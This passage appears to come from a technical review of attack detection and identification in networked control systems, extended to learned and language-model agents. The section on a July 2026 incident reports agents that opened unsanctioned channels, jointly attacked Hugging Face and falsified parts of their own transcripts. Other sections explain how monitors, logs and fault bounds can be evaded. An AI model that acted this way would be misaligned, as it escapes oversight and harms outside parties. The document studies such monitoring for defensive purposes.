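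They then broke into the plant's network, which does not authenticate its messages, and sent the controller false high readings so that the pump kept running. A fixed threshold on the residual and a cumulative sum both raised an alarm. In another attack, the pump kept running after the command to stop and sent back a message that it was off, and only the cumulative sum detected this. The cumulative sum also detected several random attacks, so a conventional evaluation would have given it a detection rate of 100%.

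### How much damage can an undetected attacker do?

That perfect score is weak evidence of how well a monitor handles an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and keeps every error just small enough to avoid an alarm. The detection rate is then zero by definition, so Urbina and colleagues instead measure how far the attacker can push the plant per unit of time without an alarm. They compare detectors at the same average time between false alarms.

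Their tank experiment shows why the choice of test matters. The model predicts the next level from the last reading:

$$h(t+1)=h(t)+\frac{Q_{\text{in}}(t)-Q_{\text{out}}(t)}{\text{area of the tank}},$$

where $Q_{\text{in}}$ and $Q_{\text{out}}$ are the volumes flowing in and out during the step. Because the prediction starts from the false reading, small shifts add up. If the alarm threshold is 5 mm and there is no noise, the attacker can shift the reading by 5 mm every time, or 500 mm over 100 readings. Against a cumulative sum with a bias of 1 mm and a threshold of 10 mm, he can shift the first reading by 11 mm and each later one by only 1 mm, which makes 110 mm.

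The tank overflows if the false level falls 0.3 m behind the real one. In 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each, the fixed threshold prevented a spill only when it was set so low that it often raised false alarms. The cumulative sum prevented a spill while raising a false alarm every 170 minutes on average, or eight or nine a day from a single tank. This estimate is rough because the eight hours of normal data contain only about three such intervals.

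The acid stage was harder to protect because its behaviour is nonlinear. A pH below 5 damages the plant's membranes. When the monitor used a linear model, the attacker pushed the pH below 5 in less than three minutes without raising an alarm. The best nonlinear model delayed this to more than five minutes, but none of the models prevented it indefinitely.

Urbina and colleagues also recorded the traffic of a large American water utility with more than 100 controllers, and calculated what an undetected attacker could have done. The cumulative sum again limited the attacker more than the fixed threshold did. Predicting a signal from a second, strongly correlated signal limited the attacker further, as long as he controlled only one of the two. But their plots cover at most 1,000 seconds between false alarms, so even at the plotted setting with the fewest false alarms, an operator would get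 one about every 17 minutes from a single signal.

Attacks that keep the residual below its threshold can still be detected from the noise in the residual. According to an abstract in the archive of CPS-VO, an online community for research on cyber-physical systems, this noise is distinctive enough to identify the sensor. In tests on SWaT and on a water-distribution testbed, a learning algorithm identified many of the sensors with more than 90% accuracy. It also detected attacks designed to evade the statistical detectors.

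### The BATADAL competition

The Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms (BATADAL) compared the detectors of seven teams on a water network with seven tanks, eleven pumps and a valve. The organisers supplied a year of normal hourly data, six months of data with seven attacks, and three months of test data with seven more. Most of the attackers concealed their actions by replaying or shifting sensor readings. According to *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025), the only team to use a model-based method did best.

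*AquaSense-ICS* (2026) points out that the network is real but the data come entirely from a hydraulic simulation. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) adds that the data have little noise, which makes detection easier. Monitors that check physical relations benefit most, because those relations hold almost exactly in such data.

Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, used a language model to write a detector for the same benchmark. The model reads a description of the plant, proposes relations and tests them on normal data. For example, a pump that is off should have no flow, and a tank's level should change by inflow minus outflow. Least squares then gives the coefficients. The finished detector is a fixed set of about twenty parity relations and runs without the language model. Its alarm threshold is set using only normal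 data.

These results are from the three-month test. Precision is the share of flagged hours that were under attack, recall is the share of attacked hours that the detector flagged, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Average precision measures how well the detector ranks attacked hours above normal ones, without fixing a threshold.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average precision | Competition score |
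|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Recurrent forecaster | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Relations written by Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Relations written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The learned detectors detect the start of most attacks but stop detecting them once the concealment begins. A replayed reading looks normal by itself, but it no longer fits the readings of a neighbouring sensor. In one attack, the replayed pressures of a pumping station no longer matched the live pressures of the station next to it.

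A language model may have seen this public benchmark during training. Opus agents that saw only anonymous signal names still reached an F1 of 0.86, which makes it less likely that they were repeating a known solution. Testing the relations on data mattered more than seeing the real signal names, since F1 fell by 0.28 when Opus wrote the relations from the description alone.

Opus's detectors found all seven attacks in four of five runs and six in the fifth. For every attack they found, the relation with the largest residual included the attacked component. This is weaker than the identification a bank of observers provides, because a large residual in a relation between two stations doesn't show which one was attacked. One attack remained nearly invisible to every detector. The attacker changed a tank level reading on its way to a controller while the reported level stayed within its usual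 range, and Opus's relations flagged 19% of that attack's duration.

### Scores that flatter a detector

The competition score is the average of a score for early detection and a score for classification. The classification score is the mean of two shares: the share of attacked hours and the share of normal hours that the detector classifies correctly. An alarm that never stops would get 1 for speed and 0.5 for classification, for a total score of 0.75, which is higher than the scores of four of the six statistical and learned detectors that Ruzbahani and colleagues tested. A detector that sounds for only the first hour of each attack would also score slightly above 0.75.

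Some evaluations go further and count a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any sample in it. On the SWaT recording this rule can make a useless detector look excellent. Suppose a detector ignores the data and raises an alarm at random in 1% of samples. The recording has 54,621 attacked samples and 395,298 normal ones, so 36 attacks of equal length would last about 25 minutes each. The random detector would almost certainly hit every attack at least once:

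| Scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sample counts separately | 12% | 1% | 0.02 |
| One hit counts for the whole attack | 93% | 100% | 0.97 |

F1 scores from different papers may not be comparable, because papers can use different scoring rules. *SRLR* (2025), a study of attacks on programmable controllers, reports two versions of F1 for each detector, and one detector scores 0.72 on one version and 0.99 on the other.

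The threshold can mislead in a similar way. In the BATADAL table, the recurrent forecaster ranks the hours better than the recurrent autoencoder, but it has a lower F1 because its threshold misses more attacks. Part of Sonnet's lead over principal components also seems to come from a better-placed threshold, since their average precisions are nearly equal. The order could have changed if the evaluators had chosen each threshold after seeing the attacks, but an operator has to set the threshold before the first attack.

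The choice of test samples can also make the task easier than it is in use. *A Single-Point Measurement Framework for Robust Cyber-Attack Diagnosis in Smart Microgrids* (2025) simulates four inverters and cuts its samples into 0.2-second windows centred on the moment of the fault, which a monitor in use doesn't know. Of the 5,600 samples, 4,800 contain a fault, so a program that always reported a fault would be right 86% of the time.

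### Microgrids, vehicle platoons and robots

Recent tests of unknown-input observers come closer to using physical hardware. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three linked microgrids on real-time simulators, with some of the controllers on separate small computers and an emulated communication network (*Hierarchical Sensor-Spoofing Defence Framework for Networked DC Microgrids via Cyber-Physical Coordination*). Because the circuits were simulated, the setup tested the controllers and communication more than the physics.

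Each power unit has an observer that ignores the unknown load current. An attacker can exploit this by adding errors $\phi$ to the voltage and current readings that look like the effect of a change in load, which leaves the residual unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore use the defence of changing the model. Once they suspect an attack, they change a resistance in every unit, and the residual gains the term

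$$T(\tilde A-A)\,\phi$$

at each step, where $A$ and $\tilde A$ describe the unit before and after the change, and $T$ is the observer's matrix that removes the unknown input. Changing the capacitance would not work, because it affects only the equation that $T$ removes.

In the experiment, the attacker falsified readings in two units of one microgrid at 8 seconds. A check of the currents at the microgrid's connection point, using protected sensors, raised an alarm at once. The resistances changed at 10 seconds. The residuals of the two attacked units then quickly crossed their thresholds, so the observers identified both. The extra resistance wastes power, so the operator would not want to leave it in place.

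Evidence for vehicle platoons still comes from simulators. *Assessment of Cyberattack Detection-Isolation Algorithm for CAV Platoons Using SUMO* (Ghosh and Roy, 2025) simulates a leader and 11 followers on a ring road, with position data available 20 times a second. Each follower has an observer that predicts its distance to the vehicle ahead. The algorithm flags a vehicle if its squared prediction error exceeds that of the vehicle in front by more than a threshold. In three runs, the attacker targeted vehicle 8.

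| Attack on vehicle 8 | Effect | Time to flag vehicle 8 |
|---|---|---|
| False data on the link between vehicles | The spacing in the platoon becomes unstable | 8 s |
| False driving mode from the roadside network | The vehicle falls behind | 6 s |
| Jammed roadside signal on entering a city | The vehicle follows too closely | 5 s |

The algorithm flagged the right vehicle each time, and another residual correctly distinguished attacks on the roadside network from the attack on the link between vehicles. But a follower at motorway settings keeps a half-second gap, so five seconds may be too long to prevent a collision. Ghosh and Roy report no false-alarm rate and attack only one vehicle at a time.

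Monitors for robot teams have been tested on real machines, where identifying the wrong robot is a visible problem. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), robots estimate a quantity together and expel members they judge to be Byzantine. In one simulated experiment, robots kept joining, and each newcomer had a 50% chance of being Byzantine. The swarm removed Byzantine robots but also many honest ones, partly because honest estimates varied widely and partly because a rule against collusion flags estimates suspiciously close to the swarm's mean. Honest robots also approach that mean as the swarm converges. The researchers also demonstrated their defence against a Byzantine takeover on real robots, in a set-up reduced to suit the battery life and number of robots available.

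*Swarm Oracle* (2025) weights each robot by its past performance instead of expelling it. A robot that recovers can regain its weight, so a false accusation does less lasting harm. The paper argues that robots often cannot distinguish a fault from an attack, since a robot with a dirty sensor sends the same wrong values as a malicious one.

Some field tests leave out the detection step. *Aerial Robots Persistent Monitoring and Target Detection* (2025) flew five drones and made three fail in turn, but assumed that the neighbours would notice each failure promptly, so it tested only how the team reorganised afterwards.

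### From the theory to the plant

**Model error.** The microgrid study gives the clearest measurements of how an inexact model degrades a monitor. Liu and colleagues varied the electrical parameters at random and recorded how often the check at the connection point raised a false alarm. The columns give the standard deviation of the parameter error.

| Threshold | False alarms, 1% error | 3% error | 5% error | Largest missed power-sharing error |
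|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 54% | 71% | 2 W |
| 0.065 (used in the experiment) | 0.0006% | 4.7% | 23% | 3.5 W |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.23% | 6.4% | 5 W |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025% | 9 W |

Liu and colleagues consider 5% a realistic drift from temperature and ageing. With that much drift, the threshold from their experiment raises a false alarm in almost a quarter of the checks, and each false alarm would prompt an unnecessary change of resistance. A threshold of 0.2 nearly eliminates false alarms but lets the attacker do more than twice as much damage.

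Engineers can refit a model as the plant ages, but slow attacks can then contaminate the model, just as they can contaminate the forecasting model's history. To test a relation, Ruzbahani and colleagues fit it on one part of the normal data and check it on another, which reveals relations that drift. Their detector stays fixed after that, and they leave open how to update it when the plant changes.

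In the microgrid, a 25-millisecond delay between the two levels of control equals about 60 sampling steps. In a test with one attacked unit, this delay raised the mean error in the estimated voltage bias from 0.04 to 0.30 volts. The observer had already identified the unit, so the delay made the correction of its readings less accurate.

None of these experiments measures how packet loss affects identification. *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) leaves delay, packet loss and hardware tests to future work.

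This gap matters because a lost message can look like misbehavior. In the ring of four nodes, suppose that node 2's value falls by 1, its message gets lost, and node 1 reuses the previous value. Comparing the two routes then gives 3, the same as when node 2 added 1 to its value. Node 1 can avoid this by skipping every comparison with a missing message. Each comparison uses four received messages, so if 1% of messages get lost independently, node 1 skips about 4% of its comparisons. But a malicious node can exploit this rule by withholding a message whenever the next comparison would expose it.

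## Which of these results still hold when the nodes are learned agents?

On the test plants, engineers could write down how a healthy component behaves, even if its coefficients drifted by a few per cent. They often cannot do this for a node that learned its behaviour through training. One example is a reinforcement-learned policy, a neural network that an algorithm has adjusted by trial and error to turn observations into actions that earn a high reward. Another is a language-model agent, a program that uses a large language model to read instructions and messages, write replies and operate other software. The state of either kind of node includes whatever it remembers. For a language-model agent, that is mainly its context, the text it has read and written so far.

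The theorems on detection and identification rest on six assumptions, and training affects each of them differently.

| Assumption | Reinforcement-learned policy | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Known update rule | The owner can recompute every action from a copy of the network, but may have no rule for what a correct action is | The rule is a probability distribution over texts, which depends on the whole context |
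| Additive errors | Still definable if actions are numbers, but the effect of an error depends on the state | Two texts have no meaningful difference to add, and a message can change how its reader behaves |
| Linear dynamics | At best an approximation near one operating point | Fails |
| Fixed, known graph | Holds if agents interact only through known links and sensors | Fails if agents can use their tools to open new links |
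| Exact measurements | Sensor noise, as in other plants | Text can arrive exactly, but its truth is hard to measure |
| At most $k$ misbehaving nodes | Copies of one policy can fail together | Copies can fail together, and agents can recruit one another |

The assumption of additive errors seems safe for numerical states, because one can always define the error as the actual value minus the prescribed one. But it is useful mainly when the network is linear. The identification proofs rely on subtracting one explanation of a record from another, and the difference is a possible motion of the network only under linearity. In a nonlinear network, the observer has to compare every pair of explanations directly.

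Messages between language-model agents also make it less clear which node is misbehaving, because one agent's message can cause another to misbehave. A node in the ring that averages a false value is still following its rule, but a language-model agent that obeys a message urging it to drop its instructions departs from the update its designer prescribed. The definition of a misbehaving node ignores causes, so it counts both the sender and the agent that complied.

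### The impossibility result carries over

Identifying $k$ malicious nodes takes connectivity $2k+1$. No observer can always succeed with less, and for almost all weights an observer can succeed with this much. The first claim still holds for learned agents, because it depends only on what an observer can infer from messages.

Suppose that $2k$ nodes separate the observer from the far side of the network, and that every link is private. The information on the far side is either $a$ or $b$. Divide the $2k$ nodes into two halves, $S_1$ and $S_2$.

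- In the first case, the far side holds $a$ and the nodes of $S_1$ are Byzantine. They send nothing to the far side. Instead they run a copy of it that holds $b$ and receives nothing from $S_2$, and they deal with the observer's side as if this copy were real.
- In the second case, the far side holds $b$ and the nodes of $S_2$ do the same with a copy that holds $a$ and receives nothing from $S_1$.

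Either way, the observer receives messages from $S_1$ that fit $b$ and messages from $S_2$ that fit $a$. The construction works for any update rule that the misbehaving nodes can run themselves. If all nodes are copies of one language model, the misbehaving nodes can run the rule by giving the model the far side's instructions. If the rule includes random choices, the misbehaving nodes' copy of it draws from the same distribution, so the observer's record is equally probable in both cases.

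Dolev proves in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (1981) and *The Byzantine generals strike again* (1982) that agreement can be guaranteed only if the faulty nodes number fewer than half the connectivity and fewer than a third of all nodes. This limit, too, holds whatever protocol the other nodes use. Random choices do not remove it, but they let the nodes agree some of the time. For three nodes with one faulty, Graham and Yao calculate in *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements* (1989) that the highest achievable probability of agreement against a worst-case adversary is $(\sqrt5-1)/2$, or about 62%.

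The 1981 paper also shows that the threshold for agreement is the same whether the nodes know every route in advance or know nothing about the topology. The nodes still need to know who the members are and which neighbour each message came from, and they need a limit on delays. A network in which agents can create other agents or choose their own names may not meet these conditions.

Dolev's method for an unknown network also requires honest relays to pass messages on unaltered, and language-model agents may break this requirement without any bad intent. A receiver accepts a value once $t+1$ copies have arrived by separate routes, where $t$ is the largest number of faulty nodes. If relays paraphrase or summarise, the copies differ and the receiver accepts nothing. Letting ordinary software do the forwarding solves this.

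### Three ways around it

The construction fails if the misbehaving nodes cannot imitate the far side. With digital signatures, $S_1$ cannot forge a message from the far side containing $b$ when the far side signed only $a$. The observer then needs only one intact route to obtain the message, and agreement no longer requires that fewer than a third of the nodes be faulty. As with authenticated sensor readings, signatures do not protect against insiders, and they fail if agents share keys.

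The construction also fails if the nodes in the cut cannot send messages to the observer while sending none to the far side, as in a shared chat channel, where every member reads the same messages. *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya, 2019) studies networks in which all neighbours of a node receive its messages identically. In such networks, nodes with binary inputs can agree despite $f$ Byzantine nodes if and only if the connectivity is at least $\lfloor 3f/2\rfloor+1$ and every node has at least $2f$ neighbours. For two faulty nodes, the required connectivity is 4, compared with 5 for private links.

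Their example is a ring of five nodes, at most one of which is faulty. Node 1 sends a message to node 4 by two routes, one through nodes 2 and 3 and the other through node 5. If node 3 alters the message, node 4 receives two versions and cannot tell which is correct. But node 2 overhears the altered version and reports it to node 1. Node 1 cannot tell whether node 3 altered the message or node 2 made a false accusation, but in either case node 5 is honest, so node 1 can trust anything that node 4 sends through node 5.

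Node 4 still has not learned what node 1 sent. The result therefore covers agreement on one value and does not contradict the requirement of $2k+1$ for recovering every node's value. Khan and colleagues also study a mixed case, in which up to $t$ of the $f$ faulty nodes can send different messages to different neighbours. Agents that share a channel but can also send private messages fit this model.

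The third way is to give the observer information that does not pass through the cut, such as a log recorded on the far side.

### The missing rule

The second claim, that enough connectivity is sufficient, is no longer supported. Its proof gives the observer a procedure for testing whether each node followed its rule, so there has to be a rule. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) makes the same point about agreement. The classical theorems establish that a correct algorithm exists, but they do not imply that a language model following a prompt will behave like one.

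A learned agent is easier to check than a pump in one respect. If its owner has frozen the agent's weights and recorded its inputs and random numbers, a neighbour with a copy can rerun the computation and compare the output, much like the two-hop checks described earlier. Starting the agent from a known state also helps. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that in a consensus network with any weights, a single misbehaving node cannot hide its errors from an observer who knows the starting state.

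Recomputation detects tampering or model substitution. It cannot detect a policy that behaves badly because of its training, since the observer's copy behaves badly in the same way and the residual is zero. To detect that, the observer needs a standard of acceptable behaviour that is independent of the policy, and such a standard usually allows a range of behaviour.

The ring of four nodes shows how accepting a range of averaging rules affects the residual. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 hold 0, 6 and 3. Each node learned its rule, and the designer accepts any rule that puts between a third and a half of the weight on the node's own value and divides the rest equally between its neighbours. Node 1 still assumes equal weights when it rebuilds node 3's value from node 2's next report. It then compares the result with the correct value, 3, which it gets through node 4.

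| Behaviour of node 2 | Next value | Node 3's value, rebuilt from it | Gap between the two routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, weight 1/3 on itself | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Honest, weight 1/2 on itself | 3.75 | 5.25 | 2.25 |
| Misbehaving, weight 1/3 and an added error of 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The two honest policies differ by 0.75, which is more than the error of 0.5 that node 1 must detect. A threshold low enough to flag the misbehaving node therefore also flags an honest node that uses the other policy. Learning node 2's rule from its past behaviour would help if node 2 always used the same weight. But if the designer allows the weight to vary from step to step, an honest node with weight 4/9 would also report 3.5, so that value does not reveal misbehaviour.

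A monitor can still test relations that every acceptable policy satisfies. In the example, an honest node's next value always lies between the smallest and largest of the values it averages, so node 1 could flag a report of 7 whatever the weights are. For a language-model agent, one such relation might be that it contacts only services on an approved list. These checks catch large departures but miss any error within the accepted range. In the ring, that range shrinks as the nodes approach agreement, because it is proportional to the difference between a node's own value and its neighbours' mean. The range need not shrink for agents that write reports or make plans.

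### Randomness is a smaller problem

If the distribution of honest behaviour is known, averaging over time can compensate for the randomness of a language model's answers. For example, if node 2's reports scatter around a known rule with a standard deviation of 1, and the node adds a constant error of 0.5, the average of 36 reports has a standard deviation of one sixth. The error is then three standard deviations. Averaging does not reduce uncertainty about the rule itself, so if the rule is uncertain by 0.75, no number of reports is enough to detect the error.

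Alon, Gunby and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Deviator*, prove a general version of this. A group of players should each follow a prescribed random strategy, and an outside observer sees every action. If they all comply, the record falls in some target set with probability greater than $1-\varepsilon$. If at most one player deviates, the observer can use a rule for assigning blame such that the probability of missing the target *and* blaming an innocent player is at most

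$$2\sqrt{(m-1)\,\varepsilon},$$

where $m$ is the number of players. For ten players and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the bound is 6%. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ it is 60%, which gives little protection to the innocent. If honest players reach the target with certainty, the probability of wrongful blame can be zero.

One of their examples is a random walk that starts at 10. Two players take turns moving it one step up or down, and each is supposed to choose by tossing a fair coin. A fair walk eventually reaches zero, so if this one never does, one player has cheated, possibly while moving up and down equally often. To keep the walk above zero without an obvious upward bias, the cheat has to keep it fairly close to zero. A fair step raises the square of the position by 1 on average, so the cheat's moves have to lower it on average, and the observer can check whose moves do.

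This result assumes that the prescribed strategies are known, every action is observed and only one agent deviates. The general proof shows that a rule for assigning blame exists but does not provide one, and the explicit rule for the walk needs an infinite record. The theorem would still apply to a language model if its distribution of honest behaviour were known, but that distribution is missing.

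### Known but nonlinear rules

Systems with known but nonlinear equations fall between those with a known linear rule and those with no rule at all. Suppose a relay reports the product of the values of nodes $a$ and $b$ to the observer. An error of 1 at $a$ changes the report by the value of $b$, so the error is obvious if $b$ holds 5 and disappears if $b$ holds 0. The error's effect on the measurements therefore depends on the network's state, whereas in a linear network with fixed weights it is the same in every state.

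De Persis and Isidori (2001), in *A Geometric Approach to Nonlinear Fault Detection and Isolation*, extended the theory of Massoumnia and colleagues to nonlinear systems. In their models, each fault pushes the state in a direction that may depend on the state. To build a residual for one fault, they look for new coordinates that separate out a part of the system that is observable from the measurements and affected by that fault but not by the others. An observer for that part then gives the residual. This is the nonlinear counterpart of the partial estimate that worked for node 3 in the ring. The conditions for this method are generally local, so a residual that works near one operating point may fail elsewhere.

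A reinforcement-learned policy with known weights is a known nonlinear function, so this theory could apply in principle. Many neural networks are even piecewise linear, because each unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. Within one region of the state space, a network of such nodes follows

$$x(t+1)=A_j\,x(t)+b_j,$$

and an engineer can apply the linear tests to $A_j$. But each region has its own matrix, the number of regions can be enormous, and an error may push the state from one region into another. The guarantees for "almost all weights" don't help much here either, since training may produce exactly the kind of symmetry that makes errors cancel.

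When the equations are unknown, engineers can train a model on recorded behaviour and build the observer from it, or train a neural network to act as the observer. Either way, the residual never settles at zero, and the threshold has to allow for the largest prediction error. In the scalar example with gain 0.3, a constant fault is certain to raise an alarm only if it is at least twice the largest error per step. Engineers can estimate that error from training data, but only for the situations the data contain. A misbehaving node may drive the network into other situations, where the estimate does not apply. A language-model agent's state is a long text, and there is no practical way to apply the geometric conditions to it.

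### When nodes fail together

Every identification result assumes a limit $k$ on the number of misbehaving nodes, because the observer cannot determine that limit from messages. In an extreme case described by Dolev, every other node contradicts a sender, yet the sender and the receiver may be the only reliable nodes in the network.

Engineers usually justify a small $k$ by arguing that components fail independently. Pirani and colleagues describe redundancy as adding parts, such as extra sensors, or links between parts. Both help only if the additions do not fail at the same time as the originals. Agents that run the same model share its weights, so an input that misleads one may mislead all of them.

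Suppose that ten nodes have connectivity 7, so that they can identify three malicious nodes, and that each node misbehaves on 5% of tasks.

| How the failures arise | Tasks on which more than three nodes misbehave |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.10% |
| 1% of tasks mislead every node, and the rest of the failures are independent | 1.05% |
| Every failure is common to all nodes | 5% |

A small common cause makes the bound fail ten times as often, although each node is as reliable as before. Adding more copies of the same model leaves the failure rate in the second row above 1%. Using different models should help to the extent that their errors differ, but models trained on similar data may share weaknesses, and agents facing the same obstacle may react the same way.

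### The incident of July 2026

Both the bound and the graph failed in practice in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on computer-security tasks and meant to isolate each agent from the others. Investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared internal service and sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. It also reports that about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that, except where noted, the removals did not affect its conclusions.

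The intended graph had no links between agents, so every entry of $A$ that connects two agents would have been zero, and an observer relying on that matrix would have had no reason to look for coordination. Berwanger and Ramanujam's work on games, discussed below, and the results on unknown topologies allow for many kinds of ignorance, but all of them take the list of members or the possible observations as given. Here the agents' identities were uncertain too. The agents chose their own names on the board, and METR at first mistook one agent's name for a phase of a project.

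The 700 misbehaving agents also far exceeded any bound. Even if 1,200 nodes all had private links to one another, Dolev's threshold would allow at most 399 Byzantine nodes. The 700 were a majority of the agents on the board, so they could have won a vote that labeled the others as misbehaving.

The agents' failures were not independent. The agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake, and a common cause like this in the environment can affect agents that run different models. Other agents joined in after reading the board, which more than 50 had found within a few hours of the first message. The classical model fixes the set of misbehaving nodes in advance, but here the unplanned links between agents helped to enlarge that set.

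The case is less discouraging for detection than for identification. Many agents recognised in their own reasoning that the attack was outside their tasks, so classifying it as misbehaviour did not require a precise model of honest behaviour. A check on permitted contacts like the one described above would apply to such an attack if it covered the route the agents used.

### Logs and monitors as sensors

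In the terms of the earlier theory, a log is an additional sensor, which adds a row to $C$. It can reveal a node's inputs, actions and reasoning without relying on other nodes to relay them. An attacker who can edit the log gains a column in $D$. A log that the agent cannot write to corresponds to a protected sensor, which can raise the agent's security index more than an unprotected one can.

In the July incident, agents researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified passages, all small. The datasets also missed a small fraction of the agents' communication. An observer should therefore treat logs as sensors that can be false or incomplete. If an agent's log contradicts the record of a service it used, the observer has detected a problem but does not know which record is false. A third independent record lets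 the observer identify the false one, just as a third route does.

Whether agents can see the global state can also affect what is computable. *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring* (Berwanger and Ramanujam, 2017) studies games in which players follow an agreed plan and must all find out who departed from it. The goal is a procedure that takes any such game and either constructs a detection strategy or reports that none exists. No such procedure exists when the players cannot see the global state, but the paper gives one for games in which they can see the state and only the actions are hidden.

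Their result concerns games with finitely many states, and a language-model agent's context has far too many for the procedure to be practical. It still suggests that logging agents' states is more useful than logging only their messages. Detection in these games also depends on connectivity. In one example, nodes on a graph can only beep or stay silent, and a silent node learns only whether some neighbour beeped. Berwanger and Ramanujam observe that detection is impossible unless the graph is at least 2-connected, because every deviation needs two witnesses and information about it has to reach the other nodes by two separate paths.

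In large networks, another model will often have to read the logs. METR had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Such a monitor is a noisy sensor, and its errors may be correlated with those of other monitors. If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions, 4% get past both when their errors are independent, but 20% do when the monitors run the same model and miss the same actions. If a monitor runs the same model as the agents, whatever leads an agent to treat a harmful action as acceptable may lead the monitor to accept it too.

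## What have experiments with learned agents shown?

Anand and Pappas tested whether prompted language models reach the agreement that the classical theorems show is possible. In their experiment, 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, must agree on an integer from 0 to 50. Each starts with a random number, and in every round it sees the others' latest proposals and makes a new one. Adversarial agents try to split the group by proposing values, some near 50 and others near 0. A run succeeds if all the honest agents hold the same number after the last round.

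With 15 honest agents, an algorithm is guaranteed to exist that succeeds against up to seven Byzantine ones, since the total of 22 agents is three times seven plus one. The language models often failed against two, and sometimes with no adversary. Anand and Pappas then added a filter of the kind described earlier, which discards the $f$ highest and the $f$ lowest proposals before they reach a model. In most tests $f$ equals the true number of adversaries. Each percentage in the table comes from ten runs.

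| Test | Filter | No adversaries | 2 adversaries | 4 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | none | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| | $f$ = number of adversaries | – | 100% | 100% |
| Temperature 0.5 | none | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| | $f$ = number of adversaries | – | 100% | 100% |
| Temperature 0.7 | none | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| | $f$ = number of adversaries | – | 100% | 90% |
| Misjudged number | none | 60% | 30% | 20% |
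| | $f=6$ throughout | 100% | 100% | 100% |

More rounds did not help the unfiltered agents. Against six adversaries, a number still within the guaranteed region, they failed in all 30 runs, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate between 2% and 40%, and the unfiltered success rate against two adversaries ranged from 20% to 70% in the test that varied the number of rounds. The filter's effect is still clear, because ten successes in ten imply a true rate above about 72%.

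The failure is worse than the comparison with seven adversaries suggests. Anand and Pappas call their adversaries Byzantine, but each one sends the same proposal to everybody, so all honest agents know the same list of numbers. They could agree after one round by each adopting the median of that list, however many adversaries there were. Having the same list also helps explain why the filter kept working beyond the theoretical limit. Another reason, according to Anand and Pappas, is that their adversaries push towards the extremes, which the filter removes by design.

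The filter also helped when there was no adversary to remove. With $f=6$ and no adversaries, it discards 12 of the 15 proposals and leaves the models to choose among the middle three, so most of the agreement comes from the sorting. An operator who knows only an upper limit on the number of adversaries can still use the filter, at least on this task, where it doesn't matter which number the agents agree on.

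Anand and Pappas also tested a network with some links missing, where the filter's guarantee depends on a condition close to the robustness defined earlier. For any set of $B$ or fewer possible adversaries, and any two separate groups of the remaining nodes, at least one group must contain a node that hears from at least $B+1$ of the remaining nodes outside its group. They checked every division of their network and found that the condition holds for up to four adversaries and fails for five.

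Agreement was frequent with up to four adversaries and rarer beyond that, as the condition would suggest. But more adversaries make agreement harder in any network, so results from a single network cannot establish that the condition predicts where agreement starts to fail. The filter added little in this network, which Anand and Pappas attribute to the dense wiring. Yet the unfiltered agents failed in a complete network, which is denser still. Agents with fewer neighbours read shorter lists, which a small model may handle better.

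The adversaries did not know about the filter and had instructions to push towards the extremes, so the runs do not test the filter's weakness against believable values. The filter does not identify adversaries, so the runs test only whether the agents can agree.

### Failure without an adversary

Anand and Pappas built on *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), in which groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents attempt a similar task using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The agents explain their proposals to one another and vote on when to stop. A run ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop or after 50 rounds. Success is harder to achieve than in Anand and Pappas's study because the agreed number must also be one that an honest agent started with.

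In 600 runs without any adversary, the agents succeeded 41.6% of the time. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Saying in the prompt that adversaries might be present, although none were, lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four adversaries to eight honest copies of the larger model. The success rate collapsed with even one adversary. Most failed runs reached the time limit, and the honest agents rarely settled on a bad number.

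The rules of the game may account for part of this. The adversaries are advised to vote to continue. With three or four of them, there are 11 or 12 agents in total and a two-thirds majority takes eight votes, so all eight honest agents have to vote to stop in the same round. The honest agents are also told at one point that *all* agents must propose the same value, which cannot happen while an adversary proposes a different one. An agent that takes this literally will never vote to stop. The voting rule is not the whole explanation, though, because Anand and Pappas removed the vote and fixed the number of rounds, and their unfiltered agents still failed.

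More capable models do better but are still vulnerable. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one malicious insider lowered the rate of agreement in small groups of GPT-4o agents from 95% to 86%, or to 83% when they trained the insider to disrupt agreement.

### Asking the same question many times

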